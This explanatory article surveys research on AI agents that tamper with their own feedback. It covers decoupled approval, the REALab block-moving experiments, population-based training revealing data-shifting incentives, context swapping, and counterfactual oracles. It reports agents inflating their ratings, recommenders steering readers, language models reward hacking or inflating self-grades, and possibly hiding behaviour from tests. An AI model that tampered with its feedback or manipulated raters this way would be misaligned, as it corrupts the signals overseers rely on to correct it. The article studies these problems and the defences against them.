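Myopic training gives an agent no reason to prepare for later manipulation, but it still rewards an action that inflates its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) aims to remove this reward. At each step, the agent takes one action, asks the overseer to rate a second, separately drawn action, and learns only from that rating.

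Decoupled approval addresses tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its feedback instead of doing its task. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise. The assistant has then changed the feedback itself, which standard reinforcement learning assumes an agent cannot influence.

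### Approval-directed agents

The method builds on a 2014 proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would therefore play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

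Christiano thought this limit was tolerable because most of the ratings are hypothetical. Arthur can estimate what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with help from assistants and powerful computers. Hugh can also judge small decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, and a system that makes many small decisions well can be much smarter than he is.

In one version, Arthur learns what Hugh approves of from examples that Hugh occasionally enters. Christiano expected that Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, since it only predicts them and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. But an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm makes an action more likely whenever a high rating follows it, even if the action itself inflated the rating. A designer who trains an approval-directed agent this way has to prevent that separately.

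Uesato and colleagues do this by choosing which actions the overseer rates. When they announced the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues said the algorithm was closely related to approval direction and to counterfactual oracles, which learn only from answers their supervisors never saw.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states, and a reward function. Kumar and colleagues extend this to a *corrupt feedback* decision process, in which the reward function serves only to measure how well the agent does. The agent learns from separate feedback, which its actions can alter.

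In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k, which for approval feedback is also a possible action. The overseer's true rating of the query is δ(s, k). The world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a version of the rating that may depend on s′. In the assistant example, the reward function represents what the user would have wanted before any manipulation. If the assistant changes the user's mind, the resulting change in the ratings counts as corruption, even if the user gives the new ratings sincerely.

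No algorithm can learn under every kind of corruption. For instance, if every rating arrives as the same number, the ratings carry no information about the task. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is *additive* and *query-independent*, so that the agent receives

δ(s, k) + b(s′),

where the bonus b(s′) depends on the new state but not on the query. A user who becomes generous and adds two points to every rating fits this assumption. A user who comes to love games and raises only the ratings of games does not.

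### The algorithm

A policy gradient algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π to make an action more likely in proportion to the feedback on it. The decoupled version repeats five steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and independently draw a query k from the same policy.
3. Take the action a, which moves the world to s′.
4. Receive the overseer's rating of k in state s, including any corruption from s′. Call this number d.
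5. Change θ by α d ∇log π(k|s), where α is the step size.

The last step changes the probability of the queried action k, not of the action taken, a. The coupled version differs only in the second step, where it sets k equal to a. In both versions, the discount factor is zero because the rating already covers the action's expected long-run consequences.

Uesato and colleagues explain the idea by comparing it to an agent that describes each action to a person and waits for a rating before carrying it out. The action can't corrupt its own rating because the rating comes first, but a person would have to approve every step in real time. With separate queries, the overseer can rate them later, even though some of the agent's actions may have affected the ratings by then.

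The term *decoupled performative risk* uses "decoupled" in a different sense. It refers to the loss of one model on the data that results from deploying another, and it involves no separately drawn queries.

### Why the corruption cancels

Apart from the step size, the average update in state s is

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[b(s′)] E[∇log π(k|s)].

The last product is possible because s′ depends on the action and not on the query, and the agent draws the two independently. Its second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all queries sum to one:

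E[∇log π(k|s)] = Σ π(k|s) × ∇π(k|s)/π(k|s) = ∇ Σ π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0.

Only the first term remains, which is the update the agent would receive if nobody could corrupt the ratings. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise tampering.

In coupled training, the bonus and the gradient depend on the same action, so the second term becomes E[b(s′) ∇log π(a|s)]. This is the gradient of the average bonus, and following it increases corruption. The term corresponds to the steering term in the gradient of performative risk, since it rewards the agent for changing its feedback.

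The bonus cancels on average over many draws. Each update still contains it, so heavy corruption makes decoupled training noisier without pushing it in a consistent direction.

### An example with two actions

Suppose a good action has an approval of 1 and a tampering action has an approval of 0. Tampering also adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action that rating is about. If the agent tampers half the time, the average rating in coupled training is 10 for tampering and 1 for the good action, so training reinforces tampering. In decoupled training, the agent is equally likely to be tampering whichever action it asks about, so both ratings gain 5 on average, which gives tampering 5 and the good action 6.

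More generally, if the agent tampers with probability p, the expected feedback under decoupled training is 10p for tampering and 1 + 10p for the good action, so the good action scores 1 higher for any value of p.

Uesato and colleagues ran an experiment with these numbers from 100 random starting points. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients learned to choose the good action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, while those trained with coupled policy gradients did so in none. From the least favourable starting points, the decoupled agent hardly ever tried the good action and never learned to prefer it.

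Suppose that tampering raises only the ratings of tampering, as when an assistant talks its user into liking what it does. Under decoupled training, the average rating is then 10p for tampering and 1 for the good action.

| Training | Ratings that tampering raises | Average rating of tampering at p = ½ | Average rating of the good action at p = ½ | When training reinforces tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
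| Coupled | All | 10 | 1 | At any p |
| Decoupled | All | 5 | 6 | Never |
| Decoupled | Only those of tampering | 5 | 1 | If p exceeds 0.1 |

When p is above 0.1, each update on average makes tampering more common, which inflates its ratings further, while at lower rates tampering dies out. This threshold comes from an illustrative calculation, not from Uesato and colleagues. They call such actions *self-aggrandizing* and acknowledge that these actions make their assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling still works if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action, and the example is consistent with this.

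How rare tampering must be for training not to reinforce it depends on the size of the bonus and how long it lasts. Raising the bonus from 10 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 10% to 0.1%. If each act of tampering inflates ratings for 20 steps, an agent that tampers in only 1% of steps still affects about 18% of the ratings, and training would reinforce tampering even with the original bonus of 10. A user who acquires a lasting taste for games is an example of such a lasting effect.

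### Update incentives and convergence incentives

Uesato and colleagues distinguish two ways an algorithm can favour a behaviour. Its *update incentives* concern the direction in which it pushes the policy at each step, and they are aligned if the average update never lowers the expected true approval in any state. Its *convergence incentives* concern the policy it finally reaches, and they are aligned if that policy chooses the actions with the highest approval.

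Decoupled policy gradients provably have aligned update incentives when a single parameter sets the mix between two fixed policies. Convergence to the best policy follows only if expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, so that gradient ascent can't get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. Neural networks generally do not satisfy this condition.

The second algorithm, decoupled Q-learning, has a convergence guarantee if the agent keeps a separate estimate of approval for every action in every state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Under additive, query-independent corruption, the differences between these estimates converge to the true differences in approval. The estimates may all be too high by the same amount, but this doesn't affect which action ranks first.

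This guarantee requires another adjustment because the policy changes during training. Suppose the agent from the example tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. The average ratings for tampering and the good action are 9 and 10 in the first half, and 1 and 2 in the second. The good action is rated higher in both halves, but 90% of the queries about tampering fall in the first half, when ratings are inflated, and 90% of the queries about the good action fall in the second. Over all of training, tampering therefore averages 8.2 and the good action only 2.8.

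The algorithm corrects for this with importance sampling, dividing the learning rate by the probability of the query so that rare queries count for more. Both halves then count equally, and the averages are 5 and 6. In another 100 runs of the two-action experiment, Q-learning with the correction preferred the good action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without the correction and none with coupled Q-learning.

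The episode shows that independent draws at each step are not enough to remove an incentive to tamper. The policy influences both draws, so they can still become correlated during training.

### Results in REALab

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a set of simulated three-dimensional environments, to test whether agents tamper with their feedback. The agent receives this feedback through physical objects in the environment. In the main design, the distance between two blocks encodes the current rating, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the number it learns from. Moving one block corrupts only the next rating, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

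In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

The approval ratings came from a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards. Its ratings took no account of tampering, just like those of an overseer who doesn't recognise it. The figures are averages over two training runs with different random seeds, evaluated on 5,000 episodes.

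| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the importance correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning with the correction | 12% | 11.9 |
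| Secure rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing long-run reward with myopic approval accounted for most of the drop in tampering, alone reducing the rate from 78% to 18% with policy gradients. The coupled agent mostly gathered apples, but when its route took it past a block, it picked the block up and raised its rating. Decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering. The decoupled policy gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, which disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it had nothing to gain by it.

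Decoupled Q-learning stayed above that level. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance correction may work less well with a neural network than with a table of separate estimates, but they did not establish the cause. Penalising detected tampering did not stop ordinary reinforcement learning from tampering.

The experiments used only two seeds, so small differences between agents mean little, although the team found that tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between seeds for every agent except standard reinforcement learning. The REALab environments do not strictly satisfy the assumption behind decoupling, so the results also suggest that decoupling can help when that assumption fails.

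In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the team used an overseer that had learned to disapprove of tampering. Standard reinforcement learning agents still tampered in 68% of episodes, but all the approval-based agents, coupled or decoupled, tampered in only 1% to 3%. Decoupling therefore seems to matter most when the overseer fails to recognise tampering and the agent encounters opportunities to tamper on the way to its goal.

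The team also generated 1,000 small environments at random, each with ten states, four actions and corruptions larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of the overseer's own true return. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in every environment, while coupled ones succeeded in 35% of them.

### What the overseer has to know

Decoupling protects the ratings from the agent's actions, but the agent still learns any mistakes in the overseer's judgement. Uesato and colleagues assume that approval is accurate enough for the agent to do well by maximising it at each step. Their simulated overseer had already mastered the task using secure rewards, which would not be available in the situations the method is meant for.

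Even an overseer who knows the best plan can give unhelpful ratings. In the experiments, actions were rated as if the agent would act optimally afterwards. A narrow ledge may be the best route for an agent that never slips but a poor one for an agent that often does. Ideally, the ratings would reflect the agent's current skill, but people may find it hard to rate actions this way.

The size of the ratings also affects which action the agent chooses. In an example from Arbital, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying, so it drives. Hugh can prevent this by giving a very low rating, such as −200, to crossing a bridge that collapses. The expected rating of driving then falls to 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, which is lower than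 the rating Arthur expects for staying.

The overseer must also rate actions that the agent never takes. If an assistant sends one email and asks the overseer about another, the overseer sees the reply to the first but has to imagine the reply to the second. This adds to the burden that Richard Ngo, a co-author of both 2020 papers, had described in his objections to myopic training. The overseer can't safely find out by letting a fixed model finish the task either, because Farquhar and colleagues found that this brought reward hacking back.

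Human ratings are also expensive. The agents in REALab trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but do not show that decoupled training can work with so little feedback.

The theory provides little information about how a trained agent behaves in new situations. The convergence proof for Q-learning treats every state separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns in one state to others. An agent that never gains from tampering during training might still tamper in a situation that training did not cover. Uesato and colleagues leave this question open.

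### Actions still change the world

Suppose a recommender shows readers one article and asks an editor to rate another. The rating doesn't reward the recommender for how the first article affects its readers. But that article may still change what they want to read tomorrow. If the editor approves of articles that happen to make readers more extreme, decoupled training will teach the recommender to show more of them.

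Uesato and colleagues accept this limit. They expect a decoupled agent not to pursue tampering when the overseer ignores it, but they do not expect the agent to avoid tampering. An overseer who wants the agent to leave the blocks or the readers alone has to recognise actions that would disturb them and rate those actions lower.

### Feedback for language models

Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of their answers, and people can judge an answer before anyone acts on it. The answer then can't change the world before it is rated, but its text can still influence the rater. Three recent papers study weaknesses in such feedback, but none tests sampling the action taken separately from the action rated.

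*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve plans too quickly, and training for approval then reinforces the conditions that weakened their judgement. Christiano had expected an inattentive overseer to produce a milder result, an agent that works half-heartedly. Whether decoupling would help depends on what the tired overseers approve. If they rate everything higher, the error is the same for every query and cancels. If they accept any plan with a fluent explanation, fluent plans gain more than others and the error remains.

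Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrate another error that depends on the answer. They trained a model so that its better answers to prompts containing "can you" tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning on these preferences, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

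When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" in 79% of cases. But the model trained to predict its preferences scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs, because it could not separate quality from the word that accompanied it. Drawing the rated answers separately from those given to users would not remove this bias, because the better answers would still contain the word. The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and the word into the model, so the experiment does not show how often such a link arises by itself.

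In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer questions and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an external score determined the reward. Africa and Ting call this separation decoupling, but it removes the corruptible grade from the reward altogether. Decoupled approval does not assume that a secure score exists.

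On a summarisation task, the average grade exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a 0-to-1 scale when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it was not, which is still considerable overconfidence. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a direct reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy it.

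## How a hidden incentive returns through tuning and selection

Stopped gradients, myopic training and decoupled approval all change what a single update rewards. But developers usually train several models, compare the results and continue with the best. This comparison is an outer loop around the inner loop of ordinary updates. If a learner's influence on its data improves the results that developers compare, the outer loop selects for that influence even when no inner update rewards it.

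In the earlier two-day example, myopic training favours the balanced article, which earns 0.6 clicks on each day, over the sensational one, which earns 0.5 on the first day and 0.9 on the second. Suppose two recommenders serve separate audiences. One starts with the balanced article and the other with the sensational one, and the developers keep the recommender that gets more clicks on the second day. They keep the one that started with the sensational article, so they reward a first-day action for its effect on the second day.

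### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced an automatic outer loop for tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that ordinary updates leave alone. The method starts many learners with different settings and repeats four steps:

1. Train each learner for a while with its ordinary updates.
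2. Measure each learner's performance.
3. Replace the parameters and hyperparameters of weak learners with those of strong ones.
4. Randomly alter the copied hyperparameters and continue training.

At the end of population-based training, the developers keep the learner with the best score, which need not be the training objective. Jaderberg and colleagues designed the method partly because developers often care about a quantity that gradient descent cannot optimise directly. For machine translation, they selected learners by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human reference translations. A learner could not change those references to raise its score, but a recommender scored on its own audience can gain from influencing that audience.

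*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of population based training that makes no assumptions about the model, the loss or the training procedure, and uses it to train a WaveNet model, which generates human speech. Developers could use the same system to tune a learner whose updates are myopic or have a stopped gradient.

In the version of population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested, the lowest-scoring 20% of learners copy the parameters and hyperparameters of the highest-scoring 20%. Most other tuning methods choose only hyperparameters, so they can affect a learner's behaviour only indirectly. Because population-based training also copies parameters, it can select directly for behaviour that shifts the data, and it repeats this selection many times in one training run.

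### A wrong prediction that pays later

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can improve its score either as intended or by shifting the distribution of its data. They kept the tests simple so that a learner would probably shift the distribution if the incentive to do so were revealed.

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly zero. The second has a variance of 1.

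Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the expected squared error on it from 1 to about 1.25, but reduces the expected squared error on the first number by σ² at the next step. A learner that keeps making this wrong prediction therefore has a lower total loss if σ² is above 0.25.

Gradient descent pulls the second prediction back towards zero, because each update compares it only with its target. The outer loop scores each learner by its loss on the last step of an interval. A learner that predicted above 0.5 one step earlier tends to score better, so its parameters are more likely to be copied to other learners. Learners often pursued the incentive under population-based training with a large population, but almost never did without the outer loop.

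### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In the reinforcement learning test, the agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating in either row, but it lowers the next reward by 1. Cooperating therefore gives up ½ now for a gain of 1 on the next step, which is worth γ to an agent with discount factor γ. An ordinary agent should cooperate if γ is above ½. A myopic agent, with γ = 0, should always defect. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, so the myopic agent passes, even though it earns −½ per step and would earn 0 by always cooperating.

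The agent does not observe its previous action, and its whole policy is the probability p of defecting. With the previous action held fixed, raising p increases the expected reward on the current step at a rate of ½, and a myopic update uses only this effect. Raising p also reduces the expected reward on the next step at a rate of 1, so the long-run average reward is −p/2. An outer loop that compares long-run rewards includes both effects and selects for a lower p, while the inner updates push p up.

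The plain learners used REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm, with γ = 0, and nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training with 10, 100 or 1,000 learners, without changing the reward function, and many agents learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. It was also more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy.

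### Longer horizons and correlation

Krueger and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that the outer loop optimises over a longer horizon than the inner updates. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it scored every learner on a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous action. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so it receives a higher reward.

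In their example, five agents all cooperate until one of them, A1, switches to defecting. After each step, the outer loop replaces the worst-scoring agent with a copy of the best. The table continues the example until it settles, replacing the lowest-numbered agent when several tie for worst.

| Step | Reward of A1 | Reward of A2 | Reward of A3 to A5 | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | A2 starts to defect |
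| 2 | −½ | ½ | 0 | A1 copies A2 and still defects |
| 3 | −½ | −½ | 0 | A1 returns to cooperation |
| 4 | −1 | −½ | 0 | A1 copies another cooperator |
| 5 | 0 | −½ | 0 | A2 returns to cooperation |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A2 copies another cooperator |

Defection earns ½ on an agent's first try and −½ after that, so it spreads to one other agent and then dies out. The same mechanism does not establish cooperation in a population of defectors, because a lone cooperator would earn −1 on its first step and the outer loop would immediately replace it. In the experiments, the agents started with random policies that cooperated half the time on average, so there was already cooperation to preserve.

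### Cooperation without an outer loop

To isolate the second cause, Krueger and colleagues tested myopic Q-learning with no outer loop. The agent tracked the average reward for each action. It chose an action at random in 10% of steps and otherwise chose the one with the higher average. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

Suppose the agent goes through long phases in which it plays one action in 95% of steps. In cooperative phases, defecting earns 0.45 on average and cooperating earns −0.05. In defecting phases, defecting earns −0.45 and cooperating earns −0.95. Defecting is better by 0.5 in both phases. But if the phases take up equal time, 95% of the agent's experience of cooperating comes from cooperative phases, and 95% of its experience of defecting comes from defecting phases. Cooperation therefore looks better overall, with an average of −0.095 against −0.405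 for defecting. Importance sampling corrects the same kind of error in decoupled Q-learning.

The calculation also suggests why cooperation can last. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional defections earn high rewards and raise the average reward for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect, its rewards fall, and it soon returns to cooperation. In the cooperative runs of Krueger and colleagues, both averages stayed near −0.07.

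The effect depended on giving the agent one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting and setting its initial previous action to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Even with it, only 10 of 30 runs, including the original five, led to cooperation. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, though the researchers did not prove that it would last forever.

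Economists have found a similar effect between competing algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses Q-learning algorithms that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. During cooperation, each algorithm learns what cooperating earns when its opponent also cooperates. If one starts to defect, the other soon follows, and both learn that defecting earns little. They then rarely try cooperation, so their estimates of its value stay high and they eventually return to it.

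This happens because the algorithms update their estimates more slowly for actions they rarely take. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycles disappear if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. They apply the result to pricing, where such algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without any intention to collude. The link here is between two learners' estimates, while in Krueger and colleagues' test it is between one learner's present and past behaviour.

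The Q-learners in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) observe both players' previous actions, unlike those in the other two studies. They can therefore learn to respond to the opponent's behavior, so cooperation between them would not by itself show that the correlation effect contributed.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general account of learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their action. In its example, a careful self-driving car does well in an experiment where other drivers do not know how it will behave. Once many such cars are on the road, other drivers learn that the cars are timid and cut in front of them.

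Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best available while that policy is in force. They prove that a learner that estimates the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better by ½ under a fixed policy, so only constant defection is ratifiable. Krueger and colleagues' agent kept returning to cooperation without settling on it, which is consistent with the theorem, although the theorem does not strictly cover that agent because it never stopped exploring. Bell and colleagues also show that some learners never settle on any policy, so a developer cannot assume that more training will remove the behaviour.

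### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to remove both causes. Developers run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If N exceeds the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop scores the learners.

When learners are swapped between copies of the environment, the benefit of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma goes to the next learner that enters the same copy. Cooperating lowers the learner's own score by ½ and raises a competitor's score by 1. Swapping also breaks the correlation between a learner's current policy and the previous action in its environment, because a different learner took that action.

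In the five-agent example with swapping, A1's first defection again earns ½ and spreads to A2. On the second step, A1 moves to a copy where the last agent cooperated, so A1 earns ½ again. The agent that enters A1's old copy cooperates and earns −1. If ties break as before and each agent moves to the next higher-numbered copy, all five agents defect after six rounds of copying.

In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, even with the special starting point.

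The method assumes that the copies do not influence one another. A news site could divide its readers into groups and rotate its recommenders among them, but readers in different groups might still share articles. The copies must also remain similar enough that a learner can apply what it learned in one to another.

### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. On each step:

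1. A reader arrives, and types that are more loyal to the site are more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, receives the reader's type, predicts which article the reader will click and chooses one to put at the top.
3. The reader clicks an article according to the interests of that type, and the network learns from the click by ordinary supervised learning.
4. That type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article grows.

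The simulation therefore includes covariate shift and concept shift, both of which occur under any recommender. The experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase them.

The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the readers. In one condition, they replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps, without changing any hyperparameters. They ran 20 trials with copying and 20 without, using the same random seeds in both conditions.

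Copying made the recommenders more accurate and helped them learn faster. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. In most runs, a single type of reader dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

An accurate recommender might cause more shift because it learns faster, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two conditions at equal accuracy. The copied recommenders caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more shift above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that copying reveals. This comparison suggests that selection has an effect but can't fully isolate it. A more uniform audience is easier to predict, so some recommenders may have reached high accuracy because their readers had already shifted.

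The result held for other rates of change if the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than the readers' interests did. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality, so the 60% figure does not apply to real recommenders.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or size of the shift here under population-based training, and without that training it mainly made learning harder. The copies began with the same readers but soon diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience had to predict the clicks of another. This problem did not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting was the best immediate choice in every copy.

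### Selection by deployed performance

Population-based training is one kind of outer loop. As Jaderberg and colleagues describe, developers also tune hyperparameters by hand, by trying a grid of settings, or by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past runs to choose the next settings. Developers also select between models when they choose which checkpoint (a saved version of a model) to release, or when they run an A/B test, which shows different versions to different groups of users. Designers also run an informal outer loop when they keep the features that raised a score and drop the others.

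These procedures favour steering only if a model can affect the data that determine its score. For the biased coin with μ = ε = 0.2, suppose developers have four models trained with stopped gradients that differ in their settings or in when training ended. The developers can score all four on the same past data, in which heads came up 75% of the time, or deploy each model with its own coin.

| Forecast | Loss on the same past data | Actual chance after deployment | Loss after deployment |
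|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1900 | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 80% | 0.1900 | 76% | 0.1840 |
| 85% | 0.1975 | 77% | 0.1835 |

On past data, the accurate forecast of 75% has the lowest loss. After deployment, the exaggerated forecast of 85% has the lowest loss, because it makes the coin more predictable. If developers choose the model with the lowest loss after deployment, they reward influencing the coin, even though no training update did.

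Repeated selection adds the steering term back to training. Let F be the fitting term and S the steering term. An inner update with step size η changes the parameters by −ηF. Suppose the outer loop has many models scattered around θ with variance v, and makes more copies of those with a lower loss after deployment. To a first approximation, it changes their average by −κv(F + S), where κ measures how strongly copying favours a low loss. The two changes cancel when

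F = −wS, with w = κv/(η + κv).

Without selection, w is 0 and training ends at the stable point. As selection becomes stronger relative to the inner updates, w approaches 1 and the endpoint moves towards the performative optimum. For the coin, w = ½ gives a forecast of 78.6%, although the actual chance is 75.7%. In effect, the outer loop does the same derivative-free search that some researchers use deliberately to minimise performative risk.

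The design of an A/B test affects how much it rewards steering. If a group of readers keeps the same version for months, that version benefits from any change in their tastes. If the site assigns readers to a version at random on every visit, all versions share the benefit, much as in context swapping. Long tests with fixed groups are better for finding lasting effects on readers, but they also reward versions whose lasting effects raise the score.

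If all versions of a model are scored on the same outcome, the score cannot favour one for its own influence on that outcome. For example, a newspaper might publish one bank-run forecast and score several other models on whether the run happens. But if each model makes the published forecasts for a year, comparing their records rewards models that make runs more predictable.

If developers ignore performance after deployment, they would not notice if retraining was making the deployed models worse, as in the counterexample from Miller and colleagues. They can measure deployed models to detect this without automatically keeping the version with the lowest loss, but replacing a model because of those measurements is itself a form of selection.

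### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have published a replication of the two tests with large language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, whose author helped design the original tests, proposes a replication that would either describe the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt or train a language model on it with myopic rewards. The author thinks cooperation after myopic training would be fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous.

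Both versions would be hard to interpret. The tests evaluate learning algorithms, but a pretrained model has already learned from text about people who plan ahead, so it might cooperate because it imitates them. A capable model might also recognise the test from the published paper and hide its behaviour. One participant in the discussion of the proposal suggests using an invented language to make imitation a less likely explanation.

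Language models can also respond to their own influence without any further training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose outputs change the world and thereby their later inputs. It shows that such a model can optimise an objective while in use and cause harmful side effects. A stopped gradient or a discount of zero would not prevent this, because both apply only to training updates.

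Selection by developers might also affect what a model aims at. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model could come to want deployment itself, regardless of reward. Such a model would have a reason to do well on whatever measure developers use to choose between versions, including by changing its users. The experiments of Krueger and colleagues do not test this argument about what training could produce. Their outer loop spread data-shifting behaviour among agents whose entire policy was a single number, so selection can favour this behaviour even when the learner has no aims.

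## Training on outcomes the system did not influence

Stopping gradients leaves the system's influence out of the update, but an outer loop can still reward that influence. Other methods change the score itself, so the system gains nothing from its influence even when developers select models by that score.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make pessimistic assumptions about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. They propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which works as follows:

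1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an *erasure event* E occurs. Nobody sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the true value of F and pays a reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
3. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

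The answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it, and an unread answer cannot change F. Therefore E[F | E, o] = E[F | E] for every answer o, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. An answer that would persuade users to release the oracle gets no reward for doing so, because users read it after the episode has ended. This reasoning applies even to a system that understands its own influence and searches for the highest-scoring answer, whereas stopping the gradient does not protect against such a system. It requires an automatic scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate.

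*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds: the actual world, in which people read the answer, and another in which they do not. The reward depends only on the second world. No path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no control incentive over the actual world. In the bank-run example, it would report the chance of a run among depositors who had seen no forecast from it, rather than choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90%.

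### What an unread answer costs

The oracle learns only from erased episodes. If 1% of episodes end in erasure, collecting 5,000 scored answers takes about 500,000 questions. Users can save time by asking several questions in one episode and adding up the rewards.

Someone also has to find out the true answer when nobody reads the oracle's answer. An oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone still tests the treatment after an erasure. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

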